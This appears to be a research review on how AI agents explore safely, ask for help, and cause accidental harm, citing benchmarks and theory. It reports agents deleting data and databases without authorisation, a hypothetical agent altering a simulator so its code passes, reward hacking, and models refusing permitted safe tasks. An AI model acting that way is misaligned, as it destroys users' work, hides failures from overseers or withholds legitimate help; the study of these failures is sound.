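The proof also assumes the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent has to treat the two as very different, even though they look almost the same.

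### Do stronger models know when to stop?

No existing detector is perfect, but detection might improve as models do. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, summarises tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Earlier researchers had found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, are well calibrated and that their calibration improves with capability. Plaut's group found no such improvement in models with further training for chat, which were poorly calibrated at every level of capability.

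However, both kinds of model were more likely to be right when they gave their answer a higher probability, and this link was stronger in more capable models. The probabilities can therefore be useful even if they are inaccurate. If a model gave a probability of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, its developers could have it ask for help below 0.85. They would have to find that threshold by testing, though, and it might not work for unfamiliar questions.

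An agent can also be confident because it is skilled at pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies.

Plaut's group tried several ways for this agent to decide when to ask for help. Some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simple methods did best: asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second probably worked because an agent that had missed the coin kept playing, which gave it more chances to ask. Asking after missing the coin would be too late if reaching the wrong goal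 did immediate harm.

Agents that use tools also have to notice when they lack information or permission. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested seven models on simulated work in human resources and server management. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent lacked a required detail, confirmation of an earlier step, or the user's permission, and should have stopped. In 24 safe scenarios, the user had supplied whatever was needed. With no instructions about when to stop, the models did as follows:

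| Model | Hazardous scenarios in which it stopped | Safe tasks it completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 29.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in more of the hazardous scenarios than Llama, a much smaller model, but completed only 7 of the 24 safe tasks (29%), while Llama completed 22. Opus went ahead in 38% of the hazardous scenarios, so these results give no sign that it could tell hazardous scenarios from safe ones. Llama went ahead much more often when it was safe to do so. The sample of safe tasks is small, and the figures don't show whether agents that went ahead in hazardous scenarios missed the problem or noticed it and continued anyway. Still, they show no clear tendency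 for stronger models to judge better when to stop.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite work by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested fourteen models over eighteen months. Accuracy improved substantially, but acting without the required authorisation remained one of the most persistent problems.

### When the mentor knows less than the agent

Both asking-for-help theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee little if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if nobody can mentor an agent almost always safely in some application, it may be better to avoid that application.

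However, the mentor doesn't have to be an expert. Plaut and colleagues point to Kosoy's work on delegation in environments with a finite number of states. In these environments, an agent can eventually do as well as possible if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

But a weak mentor may be much better at acting safely than at judging an agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complex and unfamiliar, even if the mentor couldn't recognise them as dangerous. For example, a junior administrator might never think of rewriting all of a data centre's routing rules at once. If an agent hands over control, the administrator will do something more ordinary, and the data centre will be safe. If the agent instead asks for approval to do the rewrite, the administrator may well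 give it.

This is why Mentee lets its mentor choose the action. Where the mentor can reliably recognise dangerous actions, Cohen and colleagues would prefer the mentor to block them instead, as in *Trial without Error*, because this interferes less with the agent's work.

Handing over control also limits what the agent can learn, because it experiences only what the mentor tries. Mentee can still outperform its mentor by planning with what it has learned, as it did on the grid. But it has no safe way to test a method that would never occur to the mentor, and a more capable agent will think of more such methods. Asking for approval would let it test them, but it would have to rely on the mentor's judgement of methods the mentor is least able to judge.

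### A guardrail that predicts but does not act

One response is to build a supervisor that improves along with the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use them to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. As a guardrail for an ordinary agent, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was higher than people were willing to accept.

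More computing power should make a guardrail such as Scientist AI safer, although it can make an agent more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent with more power to plan could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. They intend Scientist AI to score best in training when it gives the correct probabilities, so if the design works, better training should bring its estimates closer to them. The system should also avoid overconfidence. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts disaster, it should report a substantial risk instead of settling on the harmless theory.

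Scientist AI is still a research plan, and even if it were built, more computing power couldn't supply missing evidence. In the earlier example of the unmarked button, a perfect reasoner would still give a 50% chance of disaster. The guardrail would stop the agent from pressing the button, so nobody would learn what it does. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to help people design experiments, so it might suggest a safer way to find out. If there is no safer way, the agent has to go without any benefit that pressing the button might bring.

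### What caution costs

Caution reduces helpfulness much more in some experiments than in others. Plaut reports a test of 12 language models on 144 tool-use tasks, in which another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Safety improved more in commercial models than in open-weight ones, though some commercial models also lost more helpfulness. Plaut notes that the test didn't include a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

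Written instructions to be careful had more mixed results in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test. They raised the share of hazardous scenarios in which GPT-4o stopped from 53% to 83%, but the number of safe tasks it completed fell from 19 to 1. GPT-4o and the two Claude models refused nearly all the safe tasks, even though the user had already given permission. GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models improved on both safe and hazardous scenarios.

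The best results came from a separate program that checked each action for missing details, unconfirmed earlier steps and missing permission before the agent could take it. With these checks, all seven models stopped in 87.5% to 91% of hazardous scenarios and completed 75% to 92% of safe tasks. The test favoured the program, because the hazardous scenarios contained the same kinds of gap that it looked for. Somebody also has to write the rules for each tool, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think is manageable for an agent with a fixed set of tools but much harder for one with hundreds of different tools.

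Plaut argues that developers should train agents to be cautious, because no training can prepare them for every situation. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a clear counter and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. People can't watch every agent all the time, so Plaut wants agents to notice such cases and ask for help. Until help arrives, they should do nothing or take an action known to be safe. The results on quitting suggest that models already have some of this ability. But those results come from changing the prompt, so they don't show that training can make agents reliably cautious.

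Ordinary training may even teach agents to press on instead of asking for help. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, and most benchmarks reward only finished work. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit-card details. An agent might score higher on such a test by guessing a missing detail than by stopping to ask for it.

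Plaut accepts that an agent with bad motives could hide its uncertainty, and presents caution as part of training an agent well, not as a way to catch bad ones. He also accepts that there may be too few supervisors for a large number of agents. For high-stakes work, he thinks developers should not deploy agents that people can't at least partly supervise. But he expects commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway, which is one reason he also studies how agents can be cautious with nobody to ask.

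## New options and higher stakes

The main argument that safe exploration gets harder is that people give more capable agents harder tasks. Hard tasks often need methods that never came up in training, so the training signal provides little evidence about whether those methods are safe. More capable agents also have more reach, so a bad method does more damage.

Suppose a supermarket chain first has an agent write shelf labels. The agent saw thousands of labels in training, and a wrong label costs a shop a few sales. A later agent can redesign how all 400 shops order their food. It predicts that smaller, more frequent orders would reduce waste, but nobody has tried this with the chain's suppliers. If the agent makes the change and its prediction is wrong, all 400 shops run out of food.

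The later agent could be better than the earlier one at every kind of task and still make mistakes more often. With invented figures:

| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on familiar tasks | 1% | 0.1% |
| Error rate on unfamiliar tasks | 10% | 5% |
| Share of tasks that are unfamiliar | 5% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 1.45% | 2.06% |

If operators gave the later agent the same mix of tasks as the earlier one, its error rate would be only about 0.35%. So the argument depends on both how fast agents improve and how fast people move them to unfamiliar work.

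### Novelty for its own sake

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that safe exploration "becomes more difficult with increased intelligence." They suggest, for example, that a superintelligent system might kill or torture people to understand them better, or destroy the Earth simply because nobody had ever done so.

The second example assumes an agent that values novelty for its own sake. Some agents do, such as the curiosity-driven ones Williams and Yampolskiy describe, which learn to avoid dying in a video game only because restarting the level is boring. But an agent that explores to finish a task would have no reason to destroy the planet. The first example requires only an agent that finds information about people useful and gives no weight to their suffering. That agent has the wrong goal, like the customer-service agent that learned how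 to make people stop complaining. Neither example shows that a well-meaning agent would explore more dangerously as it became more intelligent.

An older case in the same guide fits the argument better, because it doesn't depend on motives. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which adjust their own model of the system they control. Some worked well for a long time and then suddenly began to oscillate. While the system ran steadily, the data varied too little to keep the controller's model accurate, so the model drifted. The oscillation supplied more varied data, which allowed the controller to correct its model, and the system settled down again.

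The controller's model drifted because it was exploring too little, so less exploration isn't always safer. Designers had no way to predict the problem, which appeared only when the controller was running a real plant. A simple thermostat can't fail this way, because it has no model to drift.

### Careful agents with harder work

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though the model apparently behaved closer to the company's intentions than any earlier release. The company attributes the added risk to the model's greater ability and more autonomous use.

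This is only indirect evidence about exploration, because the document covers harm from misaligned behaviour, such as tampering with safety research, and excludes "honest mistakes". But an agent with more access and less supervision can also do more damage by mistake.

In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to give a more capable model more responsibility, more complex and important tasks, and less active supervision. He also expects the model to go wrong in new ways. Williams and Yampolskiy add that as automation increases, operators pay less attention and understand the system less well. For example, a driver may be out of practice when a self-driving car hands back control in an emergency.

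Harder tasks also tend to be longer. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, expect that AI systems doing difficult new science would do the equivalent of years of human work, with many opportunities for irreversible, catastrophic actions. They are mainly concerned with systems that have the wrong goals, but more opportunities also raise the risk of honest mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 10 irreversible decisions in a short project, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious error. Its chance of making at least one such error is about 1%. A better agent with a tenth of that error rate has an 18% chance in a project with 2,000 such decisions.

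### The incompetence gap

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (Juggins, 2025) defines the "incompetence gap" as the difference between what an AI attempts and what it can do reliably. For example, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, and as reliable at a smaller set of simpler tasks.

The gap between what an agent attempts and what it can do reliably can stay the same in relative terms while its consequences grow. Suppose one agent reliably completes tasks that take a person up to one hour and attempts tasks of up to four hours. Its successor is reliable up to ten hours and attempts tasks of up to forty. Both attempt tasks up to four times as long as they can reliably complete, but the successor can fail on a project that would take a person a full working week.

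Juggins doubts that greater intelligence will remove the need to learn by trial and error. Knowing how to do something takes practice, and practice includes failure. Reading reduces the number of failures needed, but most of what people have written down came from trying things and seeing what happened. A superintelligent system that attempted something radically new would have no such record. Juggins therefore expects that even a system far more competent than humans could kill people by accident, for example through a mistake in advanced physics.

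One commenter replied that existing facts contain far more know-how than people have extracted from them, so a sufficiently intelligent system might work out how to do many new things without further experiments. Spaceflight offers some support for both views. Engineers could calculate a route to the Moon from known laws of motion before anyone had flown there, but they still had to test their rocket engines, and some exploded.

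The gap also depends on what an agent is willing to attempt. Juggins suggests that an agent might become risk-averse and refuse some of the tasks people give it if it knows its actions could destroy it. That would make exploration safer, but the agent would do less work for its operators.

### What training says about new methods

The reward used in training can be wrong even for familiar tasks. Anthropic checks its training environments for ways to earn reward without doing what the designers wanted. It found and fixed many problems before training Mythos Preview but did not catch every faulty environment in time. Rewards are even harder to check when an agent finds new methods, because designers can't test a reward against behaviour they haven't thought of.

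A common safeguard is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. Developers train a text-predicting base model to earn reward, but penalise it for behaviour that the original base model would be unlikely to produce. They usually measure the agent's distance from the base model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. If the base model would behave in some way with probability *p*, an agent that always does so can have a divergence as low as ln(1/*p*), which is about 10 nats for behaviour with a 1-in-22,000 chance.

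*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this safeguard may do little in novel situations. The base model only imitates people, and in a new situation it has little evidence of what they would do. A careful imitator therefore has to give some probability to behaviour that no person would choose, and an agent seeking reward can then choose that behaviour.

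Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs a higher initial probability. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that describes how people act.
2. Write a second program that matches it until some event *E*, which has never happened, and then switches to earning nearly the maximum reward.
3. Because *E* has never happened, everything the imitator has observed fits both programs equally well.
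4. The second program is longer, because it must describe *E*, the reward and how to search for a plan. If it is 30 bits longer, its probability is about a billionth of the first program's.
5. When *E* happens, the agent can follow the second program at a total cost of about 21 nats, for the rest of the period in question.

In general, the extra length is at most

*d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ),

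where *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something, *U* is the reward function, *v* is the reward the agent aims for, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and *d* is a small constant. The rule is therefore weakest after events that are new but simple to describe, such as a company's first day with a million customers.

More training data helps surprisingly little. As the data grows, it includes more of the simple events, so those that have not yet occurred are more complex and the second program gets longer. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

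They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and so did the student. The first few silences used up much of the budget. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of what remained. Agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently.

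In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Another language model chose the base model's conversations over those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents had moved further from human behaviour than their distance from the base model suggested.

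Both the theorem and the experiment involve a reward that designers would not want an agent to maximise, so they don't show that a well-meaning agent would cause harm. The imitator's uncertainty is still relevant to honest mistakes, because a well-meaning agent that relies on human examples also gets little guidance in situations those examples don't cover. The experiment did not test this in a novel or dangerous situation, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full effect.

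One proposal is to keep an agent's behavior close to that of a cautious imitator of a trusted person. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the person's behavior gives it. Suppose one explanation gives action A a 60% chance and B 40%, while another gives each 50%. The imitator then chooses A 50% of the time and B 40%, and asks for help the remaining 10%. With high probability, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the trusted person. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The approach would also rule out methods that people would never use, and some of those methods may be the reason for building a superhuman agent.

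### When random behaviour is safer than competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which an extremely competent agent does worse than one that acts at random. The paper covers objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieved them. The designer's true preferences, *r*\*, give each outcome a score between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how its environment works, but it maximises *r̂*, an imperfect substitute for *r*\*.

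They compare two ways of acting without knowing what the designer wants:

- The **contemporary value**, *V*₀, is the best average true score of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie still.
- The **primordial value**, *V̄*, is the best average true score when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something people couldn't live in.

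A result is catastrophic if its average true score is below a threshold *V*†, which lies between *V̄* + σ/2 and *V*₀. Here σ is the standard deviation of the true score when the agent maximises the arbitrary reward. The theorem gives the least information that *r̂* must contain about *r*\* for the agent to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + σ/2).

*D* is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with those two chances of heads. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. The highest of these averages is *p*.

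Suppose *V*† is 0.5, *V̄* + σ/2 is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million. *D* is about 2.3 bits, so *r̂* must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's preferences. If people supply them by choosing the better of two outcomes, each choice gives at most one bit. Collecting 2.3 million choices is expensive but possible. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion choices, which is much less realistic.

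Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far higher. They suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of safe outcomes in case some were unattainable. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough. So their conclusion holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

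The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what the agent can achieve, and that the true scores of different outcomes are independent of each other. Under the second assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes can share a score, but the agent still learns nothing about one group of outcomes from another. People and AI systems generalise more broadly than that.

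Requiring that the threshold for catastrophe be no higher than *V*₀ amounts to assuming that random behaviour is safe. That assumption is reasonable for a coding agent at a power company, which would need considerable skill even to get a harmful change accepted, but it would be wrong for a helicopter, which would soon crash if its actions were random.

Marklund and colleagues' main example shows how an agent's skill can cause harm. A power company rewards its agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could correct this fault in the reward once it knew about it, but it couldn't list every such fault in advance.

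This result is about wrong objectives and doesn't involve exploration, since an agent that already knows its environment has nothing to explore. But real agents become competent partly by exploring, so if an agent has the wrong objective, even exploring without accidents can make later harm more likely. Marklund and colleagues describe two common safeguards, staying close to a base model and stopping training early, as ways to limit what the agent learns about its environment. They prove that with such limits, a suitable objective can improve on *V*₀ even if it contains very little information about what the designer wants, provided some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Another remedy, which the main theorem doesn't cover, is to keep updating the objective while the agent works.

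### Whether prediction can keep up

A commenter on Juggins's post argues that mistakes will almost disappear at some extreme level of superintelligence, because such a system could simulate the world from its smallest parts. Fitting the simulation would take relatively little data because many of those parts are alike. A million identical molecules, for example, share the same few physical constants. The system could then use simulations of molecules to build simulations of cells that need less computation, and so on up to people and societies. The commenter makes an exception for even smarter systems, because simulating one would amount to building it.

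This would reduce errors about general laws more than errors about particular facts. The same physics applies in all 400 of the supermarket's shops, but each shop has its own staff, customers and contracts. A simulator must include those details too, and small errors in them can grow over a long plan.

Staged deployment, in which developers widen an agent's use step by step, can help them learn missing facts at lower risk. The supermarket agent could try its ordering system in one shop first, where a shortage would do little damage. But a small trial can miss the effects of a large change. A supplier that can handle one shop's orders might fail when all 400 shops switch.

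Anthropic released Mythos Preview in stages, first to its own staff and then to a limited group of customers. It relied on experience with earlier models less than before, because the jump in capability was larger than in previous releases. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

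A good record at one stage can also be misleading. Another commenter on Juggins's post expects developers to keep fixing the failures they can see until only those they can't anticipate or fix remain. A long quiet period might follow, and nobody would know when it would end. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how organisations with good safety records can become complacent and drift from their own procedures.

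The best reply to the argument from new methods is that agents should get better at predicting consequences as they become able to do more, because difficult plans require foresight. An agent that can redesign the supermarket's orders must be able to predict deliveries and sales, but it can succeed without predicting everything the plan affects. If the new orders bankrupt a small farm that the chain can easily replace, the shelves stay full and the agent's reward doesn't fall. Training therefore gives the agent less reason to learn about such side effects, unless somebody includes them in the reward.

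Behaviour also doesn't improve with every release. Anthropic found that the later Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of how well a model's behaviour matches the company's intentions, and that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Those tests don't show whether the model failed to foresee the damage or foresaw it and went ahead.

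## Whether language-model agents act on risks they can recognise

The argument that better foresight will prevent accidents assumes that agents use their foresight when they act. People often don't, as when someone in a hurry and focused on repairing a gutter climbs a ladder they know is unsafe. Researchers can test whether language models also fail to act on risks they recognise by first asking a model about a danger and then giving it a task that involves the same danger.

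### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, did this with 328 risky situations. They ran agents in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model makes up the response of every tool, and kept the records of runs in which an agent had done something risky. In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help to free up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Tang and colleagues turned each record into three tests:

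- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short description of the situation and the action, and judges whether the action is risky.
- **Identification:** the model reads the full record, including the user's request and the tools' responses, and judges whether it contains a risk.
- **Execution:** the model takes over the job just before the risky action and decides what to do next. It passes only if another language model gives its choice the top safety score, 3 out of 3.

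All nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. On average they passed 78% of the identification tests and only 13% of the execution tests.

The way Tang and colleagues chose the cases makes the gap look larger than it is. Every action was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, so 13% is not how often agents act safely in ordinary work. Comparisons between models on the same cases are more informative:

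| Model | Identified the risk | Acted safely | Acted safely with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |

For both developers, the newer model was better at identifying risks and worse at avoiding them. Across all nine models, the gap between identifying and avoiding risks was almost unrelated to general capability, as measured by people's preferences between the models' answers (a rank correlation of −0.06). The gap remained in DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, which identified 88.4% of the risks and avoided 15.6%. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how safely current agents behave, but they show that models can get better at recognising risks while getting worse at avoiding them.

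### Reminders and second opinions

When Tang and colleagues added detailed safety guidelines to the prompt (last column of the table), the newer model of each pair became slightly safer than the older one. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, from 15.6% to 69.2%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 4.9% to 16.5%. The more capable models may therefore have had more usable knowledge of the risks, but mostly didn't apply it until the prompt included the guidelines.

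Tang and colleagues' remedy is to have a second copy of the same model check each action before the agent takes it. The copy first rewrites the record as a short, general description, because the models judged risks best in that form. If it finds a risk, it explains the problem and the agent tries again. Across eight models, the average share of cases handled safely rose from 14% with no safeguards to 69% with the check, compared with 45% with the safety guidelines alone. A language model also scored all eight as more helpful with the check than without safeguards.

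Since the checker and the agent were the same model, the agent must have had much of the knowledge it needed. Tang and colleagues don't know why the agent didn't use it. They suspect that developers do most of their safety training on conversations, and that this training carries over poorly to tool use. If so, training on tool use might fix much of the problem, but better prediction alone would not.

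This kind of checker can catch only dangers that the model would recognise if asked. Nearly all the risks in these tests were recognisable in this way, unlike the unmarked button.

### Unsafe actions on the way to a finished task

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that used real tools on much longer tasks. It covers 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer through a text terminal or analysed biological data. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment, so the agent destroyed weeks of computation. The run still counted as a success because the agent finished the project.

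Rahman and colleagues had a language model audit all the runs for unsafe actions, and it flagged 65, none of which was necessary for the task. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of them, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

Those percentages describe a small and uncertain set of actions, found in at most 2.6% of runs. A second model that repeated the audit gave a different estimate of how common they were, and between 3 and 14 successful runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. The audit also pools all the agents, so it can't show whether the more capable ones were safer.

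An agent may be able to recognise a risk that it doesn't mention. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that most models, if asked, would classify clearing an unknown directory as risky. The agent in the disk example also explored too little. Listing the directory would have taken seconds and could have shown that it held an experiment.

Rahman and colleagues also examined what happened after an agent's first mistake, which human annotators located in each run. The agent went on to fail the task in 69.5% of these runs, and in 38.5% its reasoning never acknowledged the error. Agents that noticed a mistake recovered only slightly more often, if at all, than those that didn't. In software repair, agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed. In terminal work, the figures were 18% for those that noticed and 16% for those that didn't. Rahman and colleagues think the difference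 between the two kinds of work comes from feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error that the agent's reasoning missed.

They call the finding on recovery directional because it rests on smaller samples, and their preprint still has unfilled placeholders. "Recovery" also means only that the agent finished the task, so an agent that wiped a database and then completed its assignment would count as having recovered.

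Mistakes also clustered. In software repair, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this clustering probably occurs because hard tasks produce many errors, but an agent can also build on a false belief for many steps, as in the earlier company database example.

An agent can lose track of a danger it once knew about during a long task. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, ran GPT-5 and Claude models on tasks of increasing length and found that planning errors and forgotten instructions became the main causes of failure as the tasks got longer. In one example, an agent migrating a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. An agent could make this mistake even if it could answer every question about backups correctly.

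Mistakes are harder to find in such runs than in Tang and colleagues' short records. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on finding the first mistake in each failed run. The best model found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. A model with only 4 billion parameters, which Rahman and colleagues trained on the annotators' labels, did better than the leading models. Using it to pick the best of several finished attempts also raised success on one set of terminal tasks from 82% to 90%. This suggests that developers can improve a model's ability to find mistakes by training it directly, rather than by making the model larger. But choosing between finished attempts makes exploration safer only if each attempt takes place in a copy of the environment, because any damage from a rejected attempt has already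 happened.

### More accurate, but not much more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and scored their reliability separately from their accuracy. Reliability combined consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated attempts), robustness (whether it copes with faults and rewording) and predictability (whether its confidence matches its results).

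Part of the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. This part is 1 if an agent succeeds in all five attempts or fails all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on a customer-service benchmark and almost none on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and file handling. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. If so, a few successful trials are a weaker guide to what a more capable agent will do next.

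This result is easy to misread as evidence that agents have become no safer. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score, because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They measured it separately, as

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity when it does).

The two bracketed terms are close to the last two factors in the expected-harm sum. On 26 customer-service tasks, recent leading models broke rules much less often than older ones, and each developer's most capable models complied best. These results are more encouraging than the group's earlier ones, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cited. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

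However, the severity scale is coarse. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1, so exposing one customer's data and exposing a million customers' data could both score 1. The results also depend on a language model's judgement of the violations, and 26 tasks are too few to reveal rare disasters.

Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI discussed these findings with Rabanser at a workshop in July 2026. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Gleave argued that reliability has to become more like a capability. Developers can predictably improve capabilities with more data and computing power, but they have no comparable method for improving reliability, and no standard benchmark measures how often an agent will delete a production database.

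Serious failures are also too rare for ordinary testing to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent destroys a database in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a developer would need to run about 30,000 tasks without such a failure, and repeat the test for each new model. Measuring accuracy takes far fewer tasks, so accuracy is easier to improve.

Gleave's point weakens the claim that ordinary progress will prevent accidents, though it also suggests that reliability would improve if developers aimed for it. Rabanser and colleagues saw the clearest progress in rule-following and calibration, which they think developers had deliberately worked on. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) improved consistency by training a small add-on to a model after each failed task, so that the lesson would last. This method, which requires the agent to fail before it can learn,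 raised the share of office-type tasks completed in all three runs from 51.6% to 64.6%.

### Older and newer models on the same tasks

Running an older and a newer model on the same tasks gives the most direct evidence on whether harmful side effects decline. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *VeriHarm-Bench* for "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but causes damage along the way. They took coding tasks that already had automatic correctness tests, changed the wording slightly, and wrote a second test for one particular kind of damage. They kept only tasks that an agent had completed while causing that damage, and chose the best 150.

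In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent can meet the request by emptying the first file after copying it. The merged file is correct, but the user has lost the original. The newer model from each developer caused the designated damage less often:

| Developer | Model | Completed the task but caused damage |
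|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 56% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Pro | 54% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Sol | 51% |

The Anthropic models differ by about 24 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the OpenAI models differ by only four or five. All four models completed nearly every task, averaging 95%, so competence at the task did not prevent the damage.

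Rates in ordinary use should be far lower, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker models had already caused damage. This selection could also make the newest models look safer than they are, since a search for tasks on which Claude Opus 5 does badly might find different ones. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the models recognise the damage, so it can't show whether the newer ones foresaw more of it or had better habits.

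*EvilGenie* (2025) found a similar trend for reward hacking, in which a coding agent passes the tests without solving the problem. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones did this less on a fixed set of problems. The paper could not rule out that the more capable models cheat on harder problems instead, which would fit the argument that capable agents make their mistakes on harder work.

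The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four coding products on 500 harmless requests, and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one test, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained rubbish and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. The agent deleted the passwords in three of the four products.

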